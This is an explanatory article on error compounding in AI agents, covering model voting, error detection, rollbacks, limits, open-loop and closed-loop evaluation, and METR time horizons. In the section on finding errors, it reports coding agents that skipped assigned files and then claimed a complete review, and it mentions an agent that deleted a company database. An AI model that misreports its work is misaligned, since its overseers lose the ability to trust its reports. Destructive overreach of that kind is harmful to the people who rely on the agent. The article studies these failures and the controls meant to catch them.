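In the method that worked best, the model looked ahead whenever its first answers disagreed. It wrote out eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chose the next move by a vote among them. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can notice only if it looks more than one move ahead.

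### Do different models make different mistakes?

The hard moves differed between models, so a vote among different models might have corrected each one's mistakes. But models share more of their errors on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

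*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models scored only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had groups of models judge which of two answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges each group was equivalent to as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges in the group and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

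| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

When one of the three frontier models in the second row was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 8%. Adding weaker models made the group more diverse but slightly less accurate than those three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier models had a smaller advantage and the mixed group did best, scoring 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three frontier models.

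Some of this correlation may come from errors in the benchmarks' answer keys, since every model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong. That would matter most for the strongest models, which make few real errors. Still, adding more judges of the same kind helps little. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of only 0.1, the votes of a thousand judges are about as informative as those of ten independent ones.

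### Finding errors sooner

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates the value of recovery with a hypothetical agent that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. While something is wrong, the agent has a 5% chance per step of doing irreversible damage. If it never recovers, it has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible damage. A 25% chance per step of recovering raises that to about 64%. Halving the error rate instead, without any recovery, would raise it from 11% to only 31%.

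Agents are not good at detecting errors on their own. In tests by Obada Kraishan, agents flagged 91% of tool faults that produced an error message but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. On the benchmark CUA-Recovery, which starts agents from 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error, the best result for noticing the error was 44%. Nolan Smyth and colleagues found that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't say they had skipped files.

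A check is therefore more useful if it relies on evidence from outside the model. Software can run the tests on a new program, compare a total with the bank statement, or count the rows that a command would delete. In the first section's example, a search for recent orders from the "dormant" accounts would have exposed the mistake, while asking the model whether its command looked right probably wouldn't have.

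The paper also judged which controls could have caught the errors in its 95 failed runs. A run can count under several controls.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| Goals and permissions fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a run that is stuck | 40% |
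| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Software tests | 21% |

Claude made these judgements by reading the transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Many of the tasks were research questions, for which no test exists, so tests would probably do better on programming tasks.

### Lower gain: fresh contexts

Dropping old text from a model's context can weaken self-conditioning, because the model's earlier mistakes are no longer in its input. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. Majority voting helped very little. The task suits this remedy because the model needs only the last total and the next number.

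Text that was correct when it was written can also mislead a model later. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that entered expenses into business software did better with only its last five tool calls in context than with the full history. The older calls described forms whose contents had since changed.

But an agent that forgets too much repeats its work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed, leaving the agents with only a short fragment. The agents redid finished tasks, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. *When to Forget* (2026) points out that records of failed attempts are useful too, because they stop an agent from trying the same thing again. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) finds that discarding the history helps when the history steers the model away from a solution, but also loses evidence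 that the agent may need to combine with later findings.

*LongDS-Bench* tested a different kind of reset, which cleared the code environment once during a long data analysis. This raised scores on tasks where the agent otherwise scored below 30% and lowered them where it otherwise scored above 70%. Part of that pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores on the same turns, and unusually low or high scores tend to move closer to the average on a second run, even without a reset.

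A fresh context works best if it starts from facts that software has just checked, such as the correct count that let all of Serval's runs recover. Starting from the agent's own notes is riskier, as in the db-2 example.

### Checkpoints and repeated actions

A rollback needs a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the state to return to. Unlike a fresh context, a rollback can repair files. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds over 15 trials, and its methods cut token use by 24–28%.

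Restoring an earlier state quickly doesn't help if the agent then makes the same mistake again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* classifies 35 of the 95 failed runs as ones where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. It attributes 56 to faults in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, which the agent would have repeated. To avoid such repeats, *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and the context together but keeps a record of the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state. The agent must give a concrete reason to use it, and keeps a lesson about what went wrong. Both approaches still depend on someone or something noticing the error.

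A rollback also can't undo what has happened outside the system. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a bank transfer and then returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and pays twice.

The same can happen without a rollback, when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. On the benchmark UndoBench, simply retrying in this situation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the service detect and ignore a repeated request. On another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a key to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The harness should store the key, because a model that rewrites the request may also generate a new key.

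### Limits that work when nobody notices

A limit on spending, speed or access restricts the damage even if every check misses the error. Suppose the company's database allows the agent to delete at most 50 accounts an hour, and staff notice the mistake after eight hours. The agent will have deleted at most 400 accounts instead of 4,000. A lower limit or quicker detection would reduce the damage further.

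Limits on access prevent some errors entirely. If the agent at PocketOS had been given an access token restricted to test data, it could not have deleted the database. Software outside the agent has to enforce such limits. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

A limit slows legitimate work as much as it slows mistakes. At 50 deletions an hour, a company that needs to delete 4,000 accounts would wait more than three days. Stopping halfway can also cause problems, for example if the agent has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. Where possible, the software should hold back related changes until all of them are ready. Cordon does this with outgoing actions, which it checks together before releasing any of them.

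Published experiments measure the effects of voting much better than those of limits. The arithmetic for limits is simple, but the amount of legitimate work they would block depends on the company. Market circuit breakers, which limit trading in a similar way, have a mixed record.

### When a correction causes harm

Corrections based on old information can overshoot. Suppose an agent orders or returns stock every day to cancel the shortage shown in a report that is two days old. If a shortage of 10 boxes appears, the shortage over the next ten days is 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40 boxes, where a minus sign means a surplus. Each correction matches the shortage on the day of the report, but the swings keep growing. If the agent corrected only a quarter of the reported shortage each day, the swings would shrink toward zero.

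Language models struggle with such delays. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, every model tested had runs that went off track after it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got into repetitive loops.

A correction can also leave the cause of an error in place. One of the systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* had a coordinator that could detect when its agents were stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but not the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop came back in a different form. In another study the paper cites, Shuyao Xiao and colleagues found that the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. Deciding case by case whether to intervene raised the success rate.

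### Which remedies suit advice, and which need a person?

Voting suits advice when the answers are short enough to compare, such as a diagnosis or a yes or no. It also suits actions, but only before the agent carries them out, since a model can propose a deletion five times without deleting anything. Checks against outside evidence suit both advice and actions. For advice, they also give the reader a better basis for judging the answer than the model's confidence.

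Rollback and limits matter mainly for agents, because advice changes nothing until someone follows it. For actions that nobody can undo, the options are to prevent the error, restrict the agent's access or have a person decide.

A person is also needed when the goal itself is hard to choose. In the sepsis task, no test or vote could settle whether to prioritize safety or the budget. Approving every command is a poor use of human attention, because people caught few of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's experiment. People can do more by setting limits, deciding between conflicting goals and reviewing the cases that automatic checks can't resolve.

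How much human review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. Veronica Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A likely reason is that the second was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

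## Can tests on recorded situations predict how a model will act?

Developers want to know how well a model works before they decide how much freedom to give it. Testing it on recorded situations is easiest, but the results can be badly misleading for a model that acts.

Suppose a self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its path, always aims 10 cm too far to the left. In a test on a recorded drive, researchers show the planner one moment at a time and compare its plan with what the human driver did. The car is in the middle of the lane at each recorded moment, because the human was driving, so the average error stays at 10 cm however long the recording lasts. When the planner drives the car, each plan starts where the last one ended. If the planner never corrects its position, the car is a metre off after ten plans and probably over the line.

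An *open-loop evaluation* scores a model's choices on recorded situations, which those choices can't change. In a *closed-loop evaluation*, the model's actions determine what it faces next, either in the real world or in a simulator.

The open-loop test measures *d*, the new error per step in the first section's rule for loops, but not the gain. A second planner might make the same 10 cm error but also remove half of any existing offset with each plan, so it would never be more than 20 cm off. Both planners get the same score because the recording contains no offset for them to correct.

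### Good predictions, bad driving

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a simulated car from camera images. They compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation was only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. They left out the worst half of the models, which probably lowered the figure, because it is easier to tell good models from terrible ones than from fairly good ones.

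Two of the models had similar average errors on the recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that always crashed had made a large error in a turn on the recordings, which barely affected its average.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a model would see after turning off course, so they partly test whether it steers back.

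*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports on planners that did well on one kind of test and badly on the other. The tests used 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from real drives, and were scored out of 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars repeat their recorded routes | Closed loop, other cars react |
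|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded route | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small neural network whose only inputs are the centerline of the lane ahead and the car's own recent movement. It has no data on other traffic, but it predicted the human drivers' routes better than any other planner tested. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations on IDM, a rule over twenty years old for following the car in front, and picks the best.

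PDM-Hybrid moves the car exactly as PDM-Closed does, because the simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan and PDM-Hybrid changes only what comes after. Its changes make the later part of the plan more like a human's route, which doubled the open-loop score.

### Making recordings more like driving

Years after these studies, distance from a recorded route is still the most common measure, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer and harder routes. Codevilla and colleagues' two best error measures had correlated with success at about 0.65, but in the new tests they correlated with overall driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. A measure that gave more weight to situations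 where the model was unsure reached 0.69.

A test can also score a plan by its likely consequences. The NAVSIM benchmark simulates each plan for four seconds and checks whether the car would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop, because the planner gets no feedback and the other cars don't react.

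*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight planners' published NAVSIM scores with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. But in a set of seven planners, the one that stayed closest to the human routes drove second worst.

SafeDrive, one of the eight planners, had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It ranked third overall on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution. Driving slightly too slowly makes little difference over four seconds, but over a whole route a slow car can miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

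NAVSIM's second version tests recovery as well. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works.

1. The planner makes a four-second plan from a real recording.
2. Software has already generated images from other places the car could have reached by then, up to 2 metres to either side of the human's route and at various distances along it.
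3. The planner makes a new plan from each of these places. The closer a place is to where its first plan would have ended, the more the new plan counts.

Across 83 planners, the result explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. Computing it took an average of 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation took 80.

The generated images also helped to show whether a planner scored badly because it recovered poorly or because the images were poor. One planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same scenes, but only 44.2 when it started from the displaced positions, so the unfamiliar positions seem to have been its main problem. Cao and colleagues checked their method only against another simulator, and they don't claim that it predicts driving on real roads.

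### Why logged clicks favour the old recommender

Recommender systems have the same problem, because a log of clicks covers only what the old system displayed. Suppose a film site randomly showed film A on 900 visits and film B on 100. Visitors clicked on A 90 times and on B 20 times, so those who saw B were twice as likely to click. If the site tests new recommenders by how many of the logged clicks they predict, one that always shows A gets 82% right and one that always shows B gets 18%.

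The reweighting that corrects police records also works here, where it is called *inverse propensity weighting*. As before, the site divides each logged result by the old system's chance of showing that item, which is 90% for A and 10% for B. To estimate how a new system would do, it also multiplies by the new system's chance of showing the item. If the new system would show A on 20% of visits and B on 80%, each click on A counts as 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each click on B counts as 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimated click rate is (90 × 0.22 + 20 × 8)/1,000, or about 18%, compared with 11% for the old system.

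This works well for a single recommendation. But if earlier recommendations affect later clicks, the site has to weight whole sessions by multiplying the weights for each step. A session in which the old system showed B five times in a row gets a weight of 8 to the power 5, or 32,768. Such sessions occur about once in 100,000. A log of a million sessions would therefore contain about ten of them, and those ten would carry a third of the total weight. A few extra clicks in them could change the estimate a lot.

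By a standard approximation, those million sessions would be about as informative as 90 sessions with the new system. If each session had ten recommendations, the million would be less informative than a single session with the new system. The method works much better if the new system resembles the old one. If the new system showed B on 15% of visits instead of 80%, a million sessions of ten recommendations would be about as informative as 760,000 sessions with the new system.

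*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". It proposes weighting each situation by how often the new system would reach it compared with how often the old one did, which avoids multiplying the weights over all the steps. But this requires estimating those frequencies from the same log. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that methods of this kind don't always give steadier estimates when the number of steps is limited.

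### Scoring an agent's next action

Question-and-answer benchmarks for language models are open-loop, because the model's answer to one question doesn't change the next. Many tests of agents that operate websites and apps are also open-loop. Researchers record a person doing a task, show the model the person's first five actions, and check whether it chooses the same sixth action.

Tests on recorded situations can make an agent look better than it is, because the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes. In the running-sum experiments, even large models that did almost perfectly with a correct history did worse when the history contained errors.

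Testing on recorded situations can also make an agent look worse than it is. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that such tests give credit only for the action the person in the recording took, when several others may be just as good. According to *UItron* (2025), one failed step fails the whole task in an offline test, whereas an agent working live can explore and recover. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% on recordings to 36% when it worked online. On a task of ten independent steps, those rates would correspond to 81% and 90% accuracy per step.

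A better-designed next-action test can be a useful guide. The test in *OpenCUA* (2025) used 100 recorded computer tasks and accepted more than one correct action at a step. Models that chose more of the right actions also completed more tasks in a live test with a limit of 15 steps, and the relationship followed a power law. The formula *p* to the power *n* is also a power law, so small differences in step accuracy can become large differences in task success. According to the paper, the match should hold when agents have few steps, because they have little time to recover from errors. The match may be much weaker in longer runs.

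### When is an open-loop test good enough?

If a model's answers don't affect later questions, an open-loop test measures the right thing. For example, when a model assesses photos of moles from different patients, a wrong answer about one patient doesn't change the next patient's photo. The test still doesn't show how many wrong answers doctors would catch.

Open-loop tests are also cheap and safe, and they use exactly the same cases for every model. Closed-loop results are noisier. According to Wang and colleagues, the same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points out of 100 between runs, which is more than the gap between many planners ranked next to each other.

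For a model that acts, an open-loop score is a better guide if the recordings include situations that the model's own errors would lead to, and if any good action gets credit. The score is also a better guide to shorter runs, because errors have less time to build up.

Tests on recorded situations predict a model's behavior better when the models being compared are similar. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared driving models of one design that differed mainly in size and amount of training. They adjusted the models to drive about equally assertively. As they used more computing power for training, both prediction errors and failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations fell. They suggest that earlier studies found weaker links between the two partly because the models in those studies differed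 in design and training goals.

An open-loop score can stop being useful once developers train a model to raise it. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a released planner to a new vehicle and city using a common method that rewards whole planned routes that score well. The planner's open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

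The car carries out only the first part of each plan before it makes a new one. A small error in speed at the start barely affects the score for the whole route, but the car repeats it in every plan. Zhu and colleagues then kept the recorded camera images but updated the car's speed and position according to the planner's own choices. They rewarded the planner based on the resulting drive and on how closely its changes in speed matched those of human drivers. Success rose to 95.2%. The closed-loop test used video generated by another model, so these figures don't come from real roads.

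### A closed loop is only as good as its simulator

In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the routes that human drivers had taken scored 100 in an open loop but only 80 in a closed loop where other cars react, even though the drivers had driven acceptably in real life. Part of the loss came from the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifted from the route. The rest is probably because a recorded route no longer fits once the other cars behave differently. Dauner and colleagues describe the reacting cars as unrealistically passive. They describe cars that repeat their recorded routes as too aggressive, because those cars ignore the car being tested.

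A simulator can also favour one kind of planner. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that nuPlan's reacting cars follow a rule similar to IDM, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. The advantage was probably small in Dauner and colleagues' test, since IDM scored almost the same when the other cars repeated their recorded routes.

How a simulator looks can change a test's result. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving model failed all three runs of a scenario in an ordinary simulator but completed all three when software made the images more realistic. With those images, its path was also closer to the one it had driven in the real world.

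The user is often the hardest thing to simulate when testing language-model agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a test of 165 customer-service tasks in which language models normally play the customers, and had 451 people play them instead. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers. With the most favourable one it succeeded in 77.8% of conversations, which made its failure rate about 40% lower than with people.

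The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more details at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Laban and Hayashi found that models get stuck on early wrong guesses when users reveal information gradually, so a simulated customer who explains everything at the start gives the agent fewer chances to make an early mistake and compound it.

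Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. If two agents are tested with different simulated users, a gap of that size may be due entirely to the simulated users.

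Better models don't reliably simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's instructions to make it behave more like the people in their study. Some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The researchers recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check that the agents still rank in the same order.

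## What do success rates on longer tasks say about compounding?

An agent working on a live task has to work with the results of its own mistakes. If those mistakes make later ones more likely, its success rate should fall faster with task length than it would if every step carried the same risk. The best-known data for checking this come from METR, which has had people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, ranging from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take more than 20 hours.

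### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It works as follows.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
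3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success on tasks of any length *t*.

The formula for the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the agent should pass 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. It should pass 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

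The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each must be a single coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Longer tasks therefore give errors more chances to affect later work, but they may also be harder in other ways.

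| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published the first four estimates in January 2026. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only about 70 minutes.

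The intervals are wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports results from a harder set of tasks. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work called for judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful.

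The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Since 2023, the 50% horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions it used. But a consistent error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

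### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. This chance per unit of task length is the *hazard rate*. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive element. An agent that passes half of all one-hour tasks will then pass a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the independence formula with minutes of human work instead of steps.

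The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. A constant hazard would also be evidence against self-conditioning as a major cause of failure, because the hazard would rise if an agent's mistakes made it steadily more error-prone.

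The human results did not fit a constant hazard as well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also pointed out that the human data pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

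### A hazard that falls with task length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with length. In terms of the 50% horizon *h*, the curve is:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if the shape *k* is 1, rises with task length if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

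An agent with a constant hazard succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. The success rate is 35% with a shape parameter of 0.6, and 41% with the human shape parameter.

Ord changed his mind within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, with most around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. METR's later measurement of Opus 4.6 also suggests a declining hazard. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes.

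### What follows from a 10-hour horizon

These curves differ most on tasks much shorter or much longer than the 50% horizon. The table shows what each implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.4% |
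| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 91 minutes | 31 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic, with the same 80% horizon | 91 minutes | 69 seconds | 16% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (human) | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 20% |

All five curves predict 50% success at ten hours. Among the Weibull curves, where a shape of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower shape means more success on tasks longer than ten hours but less on shorter ones. A company that needs 99% reliability could give this agent tasks of up to about nine minutes if the hazard is constant, but only about half a minute if the shape is 0.6.

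The human figure of 0.4 seconds is more plausible than it looks. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. If some slips happen however short the task is, a 99% horizon has little to do with task length.

It isn't yet clear from the data whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is better. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models. METR also found that the two predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Curves fitted separately to real data can differ at 80%, so the gap between them at 99% can be much larger than in the table. Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic one. He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

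Settling this would take far more short tasks than METR has. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers would need to see it pass about 300 independent tasks without a failure, and one faulty task could ruin the result. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

Failures on short tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the few that happened had flattened the curve and stretched it too far toward longer tasks.

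The choice of curve matters less for compounding, because the hazard rate also declines on long tasks under METR's logistic curve. Explaining the decline is the harder problem.

### Do agents get safer as they go on?

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard rate as a sign that models get better during a task instead of accumulating errors. If so, an agent that had worked through the first few hours of a task without failing would be fairly safe to leave unsupervised.

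But METR's data record only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong. The estimated hazard at hour three comes from comparing success on three-hour tasks with success on different, slightly longer tasks. A medical study, by contrast, can follow the same patients and record when each one dies.

Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are familiar to the agent, and it has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour on them. The other half are unfamiliar, and its hazard on those is a constant 1.0 per hour. A tester who doesn't know which tasks are which would get these results.

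| Task length | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.10 |

The apparent hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.16 after three hours, although no task's hazard changes. By then the agent has failed nearly all the unfamiliar tasks, so most of the runs that can still fail are on familiar ones. A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at one and six hours has a shape parameter of about 0.58, close to the value Ord gives for most agents.

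Mixing can even hide compounding. Suppose the agent's mistakes make it more error-prone, so its hazard on every task rises steadily to 60% above its starting level after three hours. The apparent hazard still falls, from 0.55 to 0.20. A falling curve can therefore come from agents that become more reliable during a run, stay the same or become less reliable.

Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 essay that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the combined hazard would fall even if each task's hazard were constant.

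Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks in the three-hour group would then really take one hour and others nine, which flattens the curve. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7.6 hours and raises its 80% horizon to 76 minutes. The 80% horizon goes from a tenth of the 50% horizon to a sixth, which is about half the ratio a constant hazard would give. So noise may explain part of the falling hazard, but probably not all of it.

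The gap between people and agents is also hard to interpret. The human curve's shape of 0.37 may mean that people recover better than agents. It may also reflect differences in skill, because the human curve combines results from many engineers, while each agent's curve comes from repeated runs of one model.

### Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, which METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

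The pattern holds across METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If runs were independent and followed METR's curve, the expected share would be about 60%.

Someone who wants to use an agent can't tell from its 50% horizon how much a second attempt would help, because the 50% is an average over tasks. If every task of that length had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 75%. If the agent always passed a third of the tasks, always failed another third and had a 50% chance on the rest, a second attempt would raise the rate to 58%, and no number of attempts could raise it above 67%.

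An agent that always fails a task may lack the ability to do it, or may make the same early mistake every time and build on it, much as several of Pai and Xian's runs skipped the same part of a calculation. Consistent failure is therefore evidence against random slips, but not against errors that carry over. Similarly, an agent that always passes a task may make several mistakes in each run and repair them all.

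### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a person. METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for a task's difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. If the risk of failure were the same for each minute of human time, an agent that passed 95% of two-minute tasks would pass only 46% of 30-minute ones. Something other than length must explain most of the failures, at least on these tasks.

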